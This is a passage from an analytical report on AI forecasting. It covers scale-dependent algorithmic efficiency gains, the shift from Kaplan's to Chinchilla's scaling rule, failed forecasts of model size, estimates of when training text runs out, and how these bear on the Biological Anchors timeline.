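At 10²⁰ operations the two rules are almost equally good, so a laboratory that tested them there would have had little reason to switch. The saving of 26 in the last row is relative to a model that nobody trained. Google gave PaLM a quarter of that model's parameters and over four times its tokens, so the real saving was much smaller. This version of Kaplan's rule is also harsh, since the 2020 paper's separate formula for data would give about 480 billion tokens at PaLM's compute. Anyone who quotes a gain from a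 new recipe has to say what developers would otherwise have done.

A gain of this kind is scale-dependent, meaning that the factor by which it reduces compute changes with the amount of compute used, so a small test can be badly misleading. One small test is enough to measure a scale-independent improvement, because it saves the same factor at every amount of compute.

### How much of past progress depended on scale

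If the steady rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as 22,000 times more compute. They were cautious about this number. No comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain, and they warned that some improvements might fade at large scale while others might do little at small scale.

The MIT researchers ran experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold saving. They began with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a modern 3.6-million-parameter model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer activation function (the rule for how strongly each unit in the network responds) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of marking the positions of tokens reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Different learning-rate schedules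 needed amounts of compute within 5% of each other. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that rescales the numbers inside each layer.

These savings didn't multiply. Four changes that should together have cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3.55 cut it by a factor of only 1.33 when the researchers made them all at once, or 2.7 if one compares single training runs instead of fitted curves. The researchers attribute this to the parts of a model being adapted to each other. Similarly, an engine from a Model T would run worse in a modern car than in the Model T, so someone who tested it there would overestimate how much engines had improved.

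The researchers then compared the modern model with an LSTM, the standard type of network for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. At this small scale, switching from the LSTM to the modern model cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9. Including other studies' estimates of the savings from mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers raises that factor to about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

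Training Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes revealed most of the missing gain. The avoidable part of the loss fell with compute C as C^−0.093 for the Transformer but only as C^−0.067 for the LSTM. Halving it therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM (own arithmetic: 2^(1/0.093) and 2^(1/0.067)). In the experiments, the Transformer's compute advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss was lowered. The older and newer Transformers had nearly the same exponent, so the many small improvements since 2017 reduced the compute needed by a similar factor at different scales.

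Extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which the study takes as typical of notable models in 2023, the gains are:

- from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule: 352 times
- from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's: 3.7 times
- everything else, including mixture-of-experts: 2.6 times

The gains multiply to a factor of about 3,360, so the study uses logarithms to divide the credit among them. The change of architecture gets 72% (ln 352 / ln 3,360), and the change of scaling rule gets 16% (this report's calculation). At 10¹⁶ operations, the same improvements would have cut the computing power needed by a factor of only about 20.

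The total is very uncertain. The LSTM runs ended below 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves are extrapolated by another factor of 100,000. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even if the curves still matched the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations. The total was 6,930 in the version presented at the ICML conference in 2026. Researchers also have much less experience scaling LSTMs than Transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap between the two.

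The share attributed to the two scale-dependent changes has moved much less, from 91% in the first version to 88% now, according to MIT FutureTech's own summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. That share may be too low, because the study counts mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points to two other studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with compute. Those studies disagree on its size, with one estimating a factor of 7 at 10²² operations and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰.

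### Why a yearly rate can mislead

If the main gains from better methods depend on scale, a forecaster can't simply multiply growth in compute by progress in methods, because some of that progress results from the growth in compute. The Transformer saved more compute in 2023 than in 2017 partly because developers were training much larger models, but in a statistical fit over those years the difference appears as steady invention of new methods.

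Using figures from the first version of the MIT study, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. By our own arithmetic, another thousandfold gain from methods alone (about 10 doublings) would take 5.8 years at the first rate and 10.8 years at the second. Even the slower rate is mostly due to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which can't happen again.

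The measured gain also depends on which older model is used for comparison, and this remains true even if compute keeps growing. The MIT study considers a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which the study assumes a constant twofold advantage. Both figures are correct, but only the second applies to a developer who already uses Transformers.

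Davidson replies that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months by comparing new methods with recent ones, which keeps the distortion small. That seems right for companies' internal figures, if they do measure this way, but outside forecasters mostly have estimates that span many years and several architectures.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, revisited its estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He now thinks nearly all such estimates, including his own, were misleading about where the gains came from. His model assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. One critic argues that correcting for this could make the true rate up to nine times slower. Other evidence suggests a higher rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025.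 It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and it includes gains from later training. Ho's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

That range is too wide to give a reliable date by simply dividing by the growth rate. A thousandfold gain would take ten years at 2 times a year but less than two years at 50 times a year (own arithmetic). The rate may also change, as the sudden change in OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026 showed.

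Scale dependence could make progress faster. Forethought notes that larger training runs may make useful methods easier to find, because these methods' advantage over a well-tuned older method becomes too large to miss. Methods that look worthless today could also prove useful at 10³⁰ operations, but forecasters can't tell from the past rate of progress how many such methods exist.

### Better data or better models

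The MIT experiments held the training text fixed, so they couldn't measure what better text contributes. Patel and Han tested this. They took published model recipes and public collections of text for the years from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's design to OLMo 2's, and the collections ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended to one filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and collection, with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Since losses on different training texts aren't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

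At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were largely independent, since adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two factors gives about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year, with data contributing a factor of 1.5 a year and models 1.2 (own arithmetic).

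Patel and Han give reasons why the result may not carry over to large models. A small model has limited capacity and gains a lot from removing the worst text, while poor text does little harm to a large one. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and developers of leading models train on so many tokens that they would have to repeat a filtered collection dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger, rougher one. So the factor of 12 could shrink with scale, the opposite of what happened with the Transformer. The factor of 3.7 probably understates the value of better models, because much of that research went into making very large training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured in a small experiment.

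Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, doubts that data accounts for most of the gain. He uses records from a public competition in which entrants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible, all on the same text. Methods there improved by about 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2026, faster than the 1.2 above, although some of the winning methods probably work only at that size. He also argues that OpenAI used its data badly in 2019, going through a small collection perhaps ten times when a single pass through a larger one would have taught the model more. He guesses that better text, with the amount held fixed, accounted for a factor of 2 to 4.

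The disagreement is partly about what to count. A newer collection of training text is both cleaner and larger, and Patel and Han attribute the gains from both changes to data, while Gundlach treats the larger amount as a better way of using data. The saving also depends on the test. A filter that favours educational text will help most on questions that resemble school exams, so the saving may be larger on multiple-choice benchmarks than on other kinds of work.

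## Forecasts of model size and of running out of data

Before 2022, forecasters often extrapolated the number of parameters, which developers usually published, instead of compute. For Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021), Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón collected the sizes of 139 machine-learning systems built since 1952. They chose size partly because Kaplan and colleagues had found it important for performance. From 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018, model sizes doubled every 18 to 24 months. After that, language models doubled in size every 4 to 8 months.

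Sevilla and his co-authors gave no date for any future model, and they noted that training compute and data were arguably better measures than model size. They also asked why language models had suddenly grown so fast. Perhaps new designs made better use of size, or people had realised that larger models were better. If the second explanation was right, the trend depended on what developers believed, and a new scaling rule could end it.

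The chip maker NVIDIA predicted models with 100 trillion parameters by 2023. The forecast appeared on a slide in its *GTC21 Jensen Huang keynote* (2021), which plotted seven language models, from ELMo with 94 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. AnandTech's *The NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Live Blog* (2021) also quotes a nearer forecast from the talk, "multi-trillion parameter models by next year". To meet the 2023 forecast, models would have had to double in size every four to five months after GPT-3 (own arithmetic), which is within the range that Sevilla's team had measured. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about 1.8 trillion parameters by outside estimates, or about 2% of the forecast.

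The change in scaling rule explains only part of this error. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters takes 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations under Kaplan's rule, in the form the MIT study used, and 1.2 × 10³⁰ at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 onwards, developers would reach the first amount around the start of 2026 and the second in 2032 (own arithmetic). So NVIDIA's date was too early even under the old rule, and the new rule moves the expected date back another six years.

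Forecasters kept using parameter counts for a while after Chinchilla. In July 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues still called growth in parameter counts relevant to "forecasting model size and thus AI capabilities" (*Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*).

### Three lines to January 2025

Cleo Nardo's trend lines for 45 language models help separate the effect of the training rule from that of compute. Nardo also calculated how developers would have divided the same compute if they had followed each rule exactly. The table extends the trend lines to January 2025, using this report's own calculations from Nardo's equations.

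| How developers divide compute | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| As the 45 models did, on average | 1.05 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| By Kaplan's rule | 4.3 trillion | 400 billion |
| By Chinchilla's rule | 190 billion | 9.2 trillion |

Nardo's printed equation for Kaplan's rule gives 5.5 trillion parameters, but one of its constants is miscalculated as 8.48. The correct value of 0.73 × 18.40 − 5.06 is 8.37. All three rows assume roughly 10²⁵ operations, yet the largest model is more than twenty times the size of the smallest.

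Nardo predicted that developers would follow Chinchilla's rule, and model sizes did stop growing. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) reported that the best open-weight models of December 2024, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3, had 123 billion and 70 billion parameters. The largest openly documented model he listed, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' sizes, so Erdil estimated them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens a second and cost $30. From this he estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two, and by similar reasoning that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion. If the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had continued, models would have reached nearly 10 trillion parameters.

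The forecast in the third row of the table looks successful because two errors in it partly cancel. Nardo's lines describe the average model, whereas GPT-3 in mid-2020 used about 200 times as much compute as the line shows. If the largest models had kept that lead, Chinchilla's rule would have given them some 2.2 trillion parameters by January 2025 (own arithmetic). Real models were much smaller because developers were by then overtraining them, using more data per parameter than Chinchilla's rule recommends. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, from June 2024, says that Meta overtrained Llama 3 70B tenfold. That means about 14 trillion tokens and 6 × 10²⁴ operations. For that much compute, Chinchilla's rule would have recommended 220 billion parameters, about three times the model's actual size (own arithmetic).

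Chinchilla is one of four causes that Erdil gave for the shrinkage. The others are the demand for cheap answers after ChatGPT, the growing use of inference compute, and training on text that other models have written. He called the change of scaling rule a one-time effect and expected sizes to recover. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4, but a 60% chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold over the following three years. He estimated that even the chips of 2024 could have run a model with 100 trillion parameters at about $3,000 per million tokens, but few customers would have paid that.

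Later figures also show slow growth. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026) cites a finding by the analyst firm Omdia that the parameter counts of leading models have grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. At 5% a year, models grow 28% in five years, whereas doubling every 4 to 8 months would have multiplied their size by between 180 and 33,000 (own arithmetic).

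### Which parameters count

Any such growth rate depends on how one counts parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has a total size, which determines how much memory it needs, and a much smaller active size, which determines the compute per token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters in total, about as many as Llama 3.1, but only 13 billion are active, less than a fifth of the number in Llama 3.3.

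Whether a model is overtrained can depend on whether all its parameters are counted or only the active ones. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which is about 1,300 per active parameter, or 65 times Chinchilla's ratio, but 42 per total parameter, or twice the ratio (own arithmetic). DeepMind measured the ratio on models that use all their parameters for every token, so its experiments don't show which count to use.

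This problem was already visible in 2021. Epoch AI's collection of parameter counts included a Facebook recommendation system with 12 trillion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3, and came with a warning that mixture-of-experts models reach high counts while using far less compute per parameter. A comment on *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, a forum version of the same work, added that an embedding table can hold billions of parameters but use only a handful of them for a given input. A forecast of "trillion-parameter models" could therefore come true through a design that greatly increases the parameter count with little change in training compute.

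### From a shortage of parameters to a shortage of text

In Nardo's table, Chinchilla's rule calls for 23 times as much text as Kaplan's. Under Kaplan's rule, the supply of text would hardly have mattered for years. In July 2022 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, explained the problem in a post called *chinchilla's wild implications*. Nardo reports that the post estimated all publicly available text at 3.2 trillion tokens, little more than twice what DeepMind had just used for Chinchilla. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) summarises the post's conclusion that, under Chinchilla's rule, there was enough text for a model only 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla.

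Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the post relied on DeepMind's published loss formula. The errors in that formula made text look scarcer than it was. In the PaLM example, the published constants paired about 3.3 trillion tokens with only 35 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, 3.2 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 160 billion parameters, which would take more than four times as much compute (own arithmetic).

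Nardo projected that the trend line for tokens would reach the 3.2 trillion limit in May 2025 if developers kept dividing compute as they had before, or in December 2023 if they switched to Chinchilla's rule. From then on, all further compute would have to go into larger models, so within two years a rule that favoured data would have led developers back to increasing model size. Nardo also expected companies with private text, such as Google and Facebook, to gain an advantage.

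These dates are also for the average model. Chinchilla had already been trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in early 2022. At the growth rate of Nardo's Chinchilla line, the training data of the largest models would have reached 3.2 trillion tokens about ten months later (own arithmetic).

Developers went well past this limit. Meta used about 14 trillion tokens for Llama 3 70B, the developers of Trinity Large used 17 trillion, and Alibaba used about 36 trillion for the small Qwen3-1.7B. These totals can include repeated text and text written by models, so they don't directly measure how much distinct human text exists. But they are four to eleven times the supposed limit, and the developers reached them without switching to very large models.

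### The estimate of 2022 and its correction

Villalobos and colleagues made a more careful attempt in late 2022. They projected the size of training sets in two ways: by extending the historical trend, in which the sets doubled about every 16 months, and by applying Chinchilla's rule to a forecast of training compute. They then estimated when each projection would reach the size of the stock of text.

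Estimating the stock of text was the hard part. Developers preferred high-quality text, so Villalobos and colleagues counted digitised books, scientific papers and public code. They assumed that these made up 30 to 50% of a good training set, as they did in existing ones. They inferred the amount of the rest, mostly filtered web text, from those proportions rather than counting it. Their estimate was 9 trillion words of high-quality text, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The largest training set at the time held 2 trillion. The median dates for running out of high-quality text were mid-2024 by the historical trend and early 2024 by the compute forecast. For text of any quality, they were 2032 and 2040 respectively.

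Less than two years later, Epoch AI moved its date for running out of good text to 2028, citing two sets of experiments. The first had shown that carefully filtered web text could train better models than collections of books and papers. Training data therefore didn't need to keep the old proportions of these sources, and the estimated stock of good text grew fivefold. The second had shown that a model can go through the same text several times with little loss of quality, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Applied to the earlier estimate of about 10 trillion tokens, the two changes give 100 to 250 trillion (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's new estimate was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and it predicted with 80% confidence that the stock would be fully used between 2026 and 2032.

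The 2022 paper correctly identified the main risks to its forecast. Its list of limitations included better ways of extracting good text from poor sources and the possibility that scaling laws were wrong again, but its calculation didn't account for them. Its 90% intervals for when high-quality text would run out ended in 2025 because they covered only uncertainty about the quantities in its model, not the chance that developers would change how they chose text.

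People kept citing the old date after Epoch AI had given it up. In April 2024, Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported that Stanford's annual AI Index had just warned, based on Epoch AI's earlier work, that companies might run out of text within months. Epoch AI was already preparing its revision. Sevilla told Semafor that text on the internet was growing about 7% a year and the data used for training 200%. At those rates, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text moves the date by only about two years (own arithmetic: ln 10 / ln (3/1.07) ≈ 2.2).

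### Ways around the limit

The date in the 2024 forecast depends on the training recipe as well as on the stock of text. Epoch AI estimated that there is enough text for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations if developers follow Chinchilla's rule, and it expected a run of that size in 2028. Fivefold overtraining brings the date forward to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining to 2025. In Epoch AI's simple model of developers' profits, overtraining by as much as a hundredfold could be profitable.

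Developers can also train larger models on a fixed amount of text. According to the loss formula, about half of the avoidable loss in a compute-optimal model comes from limited size and half from limited data, so even an infinitely large model would only halve that loss. Increasing size and data together would take about 50 times the compute to do the same, so the gain from increasing size alone is equivalent to at most about 50 times the compute (own arithmetic, with either set of constants). Epoch AI reached a similar figure of up to two orders of magnitude, after which progress levels off.

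That limit assumes that nothing improves except size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested how well a developer could do with fixed data and unlimited compute, in experiments that used only 200 million tokens. The best results came from combining the predictions of several models and using stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text. The usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model would have needed an estimated 5.17 times as much text to match those results, even with infinite compute. If data use triples each year, such a saving in data would postpone a shortage by about a year and a half (own arithmetic). Extrapolations suggested that the saving would persist with more text, but Epoch AI's estimate of the available stock is 1.5 million times larger than the text used in the experiments, and other savings measured in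 small experiments have changed a good deal with scale.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding this private text to the training data would delay the shortage by only about 18 months and would violate users' privacy. The text is also spread across rival companies and is probably of lower quality than web text.

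Synthetic data, text that models write for training, is the hardest to quantify. In 2024 Epoch AI considered it reliable only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. By September 2026 Patel and Han described it as widely used at the leading companies, but they hadn't tested whether it can enlarge a collection of text without making the model worse. If it can't, they point out, the improvements in data that drove much of past progress will run out, because nobody is producing another internet's worth of text. They say they have no particular reason to expect this.

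### Where the estimates stand in 2026

The 2024 range is still the one people quote. 姚 (2026) repeats the range, 2026 to 2032, in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an October article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, and describes a growing market for specialist data. One supplier, Snorkel AI, tripled its valuation in a year to over $3.5 billion. That fits Epoch AI's expectation that developers would spend much more on data as it became scarce, though investors may have other reasons to value such companies.

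The supply of text also varies by language. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that 1.3% of web content is in Chinese. If the same share held for Epoch AI's 300 trillion tokens, there would be about 4 trillion usable tokens of Chinese, a ninth of what Alibaba used for Qwen3-1.7B (own arithmetic). A developer who needs Chinese text may face a shortage long before one who can use any language.

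Qwen3, released in 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 12% of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. If data use grows two- to threefold a year, developers would reach 300 trillion between 2027 and 2028 (own arithmetic). The leading American companies don't publish their token counts and may already use more data. Results so far show little sign of a shortage. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster in February 2026, although better methods could hide a shortage for some time.

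### Errors of recipe and errors of counting

Nardo's equations allow a rough comparison between the error from using the wrong training rule and the error from miscounting the available text. With a limit of 3.2 trillion tokens, switching to Chinchilla's rule brings the date when data runs out forward by 17 months, from May 2025 to December 2023. Keeping Chinchilla's rule but raising the limit to 300 trillion moves the date from December 2023 to May 2028 (own arithmetic). The miscount therefore shifted the date about three times as much as the rule did. The forecasts of model size, by contrast, failed mainly because developers changed the training recipe, first to Chinchilla's rule and then to overtraining. Nobody had miscounted the parameters of existing models, but NVIDIA's forecast also required compute to grow faster than it did.

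The 2022 estimate from Villalobos and colleagues belongs to both groups. They counted books, papers and code, then converted that count into a stock of usable text based on how developers trained models in 2022, when developers mixed those sources with web pages in certain proportions and rarely repeated any of them. When these practices changed, the estimated stock grew about thirtyfold, although hardly any new text had been written. The figure of 300 trillion tokens also depends on training practices, because it assumes a particular standard of filtering and a few passes through the same text, and better methods could raise it again.

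## The Biological Anchors forecast before and after Chinchilla

Biological Anchors also relied on the 2020 scaling results, though less obviously than the forecasts of model size. Ajeya Cotra wrote most of it between May 2019 and July 2020 at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, which Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* defines as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". When Cotra posted it as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that its estimates were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share its graphs on social media. It still became the standard reference, and critics built their own forecasts by changing its inputs.

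### From the size of a brain to a date

The forecast compares the compute a transformative model would need with the compute a developer could afford. The main version estimates the required compute in four steps.

1. Size: a human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra's middle estimate for the model was ten times that, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains.
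2. Data: the number of training examples grows as N^0.8. Cotra took this exponent largely from Kaplan and colleagues.
3. Effective horizon length: this is how long the model has to think or act, on average, for one training example. Predicting a word takes about a second, while finding out whether a research plan worked could take months.
4. Training compute: multiply the operations per second by the horizon in seconds and by the number of examples.

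The horizon greatly affects the estimate of training compute. Suppose a model runs at 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs 10¹³ examples, a round number chosen for illustration. Training takes 10²⁹ operations with a horizon of one second and 10³⁶ with a horizon of 10⁷ seconds, or about four months (own arithmetic). Karnofsky writes that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious, partly because a model might learn a long task as a series of short ones, such as writing an essay one sentence at a time.

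Cotra therefore combined several estimates, the "anchors" of the title. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022) lists the weight Cotra gave to each.

| Anchor | Yardstick for training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of hours to days | 30% |
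| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains computed over evolutionary history | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, which leaves a tenth for requirements outside all six.

Cotra projected that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also projected that spending on the largest training run would keep rising, eventually to a trillion dollars or more. Karnofsky summarizes the resulting forecast as an over 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Other summaries put the median at 2052 or 2053, and Cotra's own estimate at the time was around 2050.

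### A larger exponent for data

Chinchilla's rule changes the second step by making data grow in proportion to N instead of N^0.8. Training compute therefore grows as N² instead of N^1.8, which raises the requirement for a model N times larger than today's by a factor of N^0.2. In the comments on nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, posted on an AI safety research forum two days after DeepMind's paper appeared, Jacob Hilton calculated that a transformative model 100,000 times larger than current ones would need ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated. He thought this would delay the date by "a few years" for anyone who trusted the brain-sized anchors, which carried 65% of the weight in her forecast.

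The delay depends on how fast effective compute grows (own arithmetic):

- at 3.6 times a year: ln 10 / ln 3.6 ≈ 1.8 years
- at 10.7 times a year: ln 10 / ln 10.7 ≈ 1.0 year

The correction is this small because Cotra had not used Kaplan's advice on dividing compute. Under that advice, tokens grow only as N^(0.27/0.73), or N^0.37, and correcting it would have multiplied the requirement for the same model by about 1,400 (own arithmetic: 100,000^0.63). Her 0.8 is much closer to a separate result in the 2020 paper, that data should grow as N^0.74 to keep a model from overfitting (learning accidental details of its training text). Nostalgebraist also found that Cotra's report used a broad range of exponents, with substantial probability on data growing at least as fast as N, and concluded that the news was "less relevant than I had thought".

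### Longer or shorter

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Hilton that Chinchilla should bring the date forward, because developers had learned how to reach any given performance with less compute and could still use the old training method if they preferred it.

nostalgebraist agreed that transformative AI should come sooner, but pointed out that Cotra's forecast would still move later. Its model has a fixed number of parameters, the number that makes it about as expensive to run as a brain. The forecast is in effect waiting for a model of a certain running cost, however good cheaper models become. Rohin Shah drew the same distinction in the Alignment Newsletter (2022). Someone who extrapolates progress should expect AI sooner after Chinchilla, while someone who changes only the data exponent in Cotra's model will get a later date. Shah wasn't sure whether one should also reduce the size of the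 model, since the reasons for choosing a brain-sized one had little to do with scaling laws.

A numerical example shows how much depends on which quantity stays fixed. A model with 100 trillion parameters would have about as many parameters as a human brain has connections. If training data grows from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens in proportion to parameter count raised to the power 0.8, this model gets 48 trillion tokens. The table compares this plan with two others, using the corrected constants for DeepMind's loss formula. The avoidable loss is the size penalty plus the data penalty. All of these calculations are this report's own, and they extrapolate far beyond the range of any experiment.

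| Plan | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized model, old exponent | 100 trillion | 48 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁸ | 0.027 |
| Same size, 20 tokens per parameter | 100 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 0.012 |
| Cheapest model with the first plan's loss | 11 trillion | 160 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 0.027 |

If model size is held fixed, training takes 41 times as much compute, which delays the forecast date by 2.9 years at 3.6-fold annual growth. If the loss is held fixed, training compute falls by a factor of 2.6 and the date comes forward by nine months. The new exponent accounts for only a factor of 3.6 in the 41-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 12 arises because GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Hilton's calculation left out this gap because it took current models as its starting point.

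A fixed loss is easier to defend as a premise than a fixed parameter count, because parameters matter only for the performance they produce. But nobody knew in 2020 what loss would correspond to human-level ability, and nobody knows now. Cotra used the size of the brain instead because she could estimate it. Chinchilla weakened the case for that substitute by outperforming a model four times its size trained with the same compute. A forecaster who still prefers to use brain size has to explain why a brain-sized model would need compute-optimal training to count as transformative.

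Kokotajlo also asked how large the effect in the other direction was. Hilton answered that it depended on whether Chinchilla amounted to several years of progress beyond what was already expected, and he doubted that it came close. Estimates of Chinchilla's saving at PaLM's scale range from 1.7 to 4 times, which mostly supports him. At 3.6-fold growth a year, those savings equal 5 to 13 months of growth. Cotra's forecast had already assumed that methods would improve by about 1.3 times a year, or 1.7 times in two years, so the lower estimate is no more than she had expected from all improvements together over two years (own arithmetic).

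Other readers questioned whether a brain learns from enough data for its size. Doubling a model's training data takes a developer as much compute as doubling its parameters. For an animal, doubling the data could mean a childhood twice as long, with more risk of dying before it reproduces, while a larger brain mainly requires more food. Evolution may therefore have favoured large brains that learn from little data. If so, a much smaller artificial model could match a human once it had enough data, and Chinchilla implies an earlier date even in a forecast based on the brain.

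This argument depends on how much data a person receives, and estimates of that differ too much to settle it. Thirty years contain about 10⁹ seconds. If each second is one example, a brain with 100 trillion connections gets 0.00001 examples per connection, far below Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. If the senses instead deliver a million bits a second, the brain gets about 10 bits per connection, which is near Chinchilla's ratio if a bit is worth a token (own arithmetic). The argument also assumes that brains and artificial networks follow the same scaling law. Brains may learn better from each example, in which case a smaller network would not catch up so easily. The biological argument therefore gives some reason to lower the size estimate, but no way to calculate by how much.

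### Room for better use of data

Cleo Nardo argued for an earlier date for a different reason. Under Kaplan's rule, performance depended mainly on the number of parameters, and language models did not seem to use parameters much less efficiently than brains do. Under Chinchilla's rule, performance depended heavily on data, which people use far more efficiently than models. Nardo's post, with a correction from a reader, assumes that a human learns from about 5 billion data points, while Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 280 times as many (own arithmetic). On this argument, models had made their progress despite a serious weakness that researchers might be able to fix.

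Nardo compared this to predicting a friend's marathon time after learning that she has been running with her shoelaces untied. Someone who knows that the friend reached the halfway point in an hour and a half should now expect a faster finish, because she will probably notice and tie them, but without her halfway time they should expect a slower one. Similarly, in the dispute over Cotra's forecast, people who started from the observed performance of models took Chinchilla as good news for progress, while people who started from an estimated requirement took it as bad news.

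One reader objected that everyone knows how to tie shoelaces, but nobody knew how to make models learn from as little data as people do, and research programmes can stall for long periods. Another pointed out that finding one large improvement leaves one fewer to find. A third thought the date might move later, because new ideas are harder to predict than growth in compute. Later experiments show that some improvement in data efficiency was possible. The best method in *Pre-training under infinite compute* reduced the data needed by about a factor of five, though only with very small training sets. That is well short of a factor of 280, and a forecaster in 2022 had no basis for predicting when even the fivefold saving would come.

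### What forecasters changed in 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She gave the reasons for an earlier date roughly in order of importance:

- A model that automates most AI research would be enough, because it would speed up everything else. She had previously imagined a model that could do nearly all remote work.
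- Such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, so training with short horizons looked more plausible.
- She gave a language model of roughly brain size, with a horizon of about one second, an anchor of its own. The old short-horizon anchor had averaged 32 seconds.
- Profits from AI, and AI systems that help with research, could make investment and progress grow faster than past trends.
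- Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.
- Her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 had been almost ten times too low.

Cotra listed Chinchilla among the reasons for a later date, along with the slow growth of commercial uses for language models. She kept the model size fixed and concluded that the model would need more data. She considered the reasons for a later date much weaker overall than those for an earlier one. The correction to computing per dollar alone, a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4, nearly cancels Hilton's factor of ten (own arithmetic). Cotra attributed most of her revision to further thought and discussion rather than events.

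Forecasts on public platforms such as Metaculus also moved earlier in spring 2022, but there is no good way to tell how much of that was due to Chinchilla. Google presented PaLM six days after DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, and OpenAI presented its image generator DALL-E 2 two days after that. In May, DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. A forecaster who changed a date in those weeks could have been reacting to any of these, and people who did react to Chinchilla disagreed about whether it should move forecasts earlier or later.

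### Where the forecast went wrong

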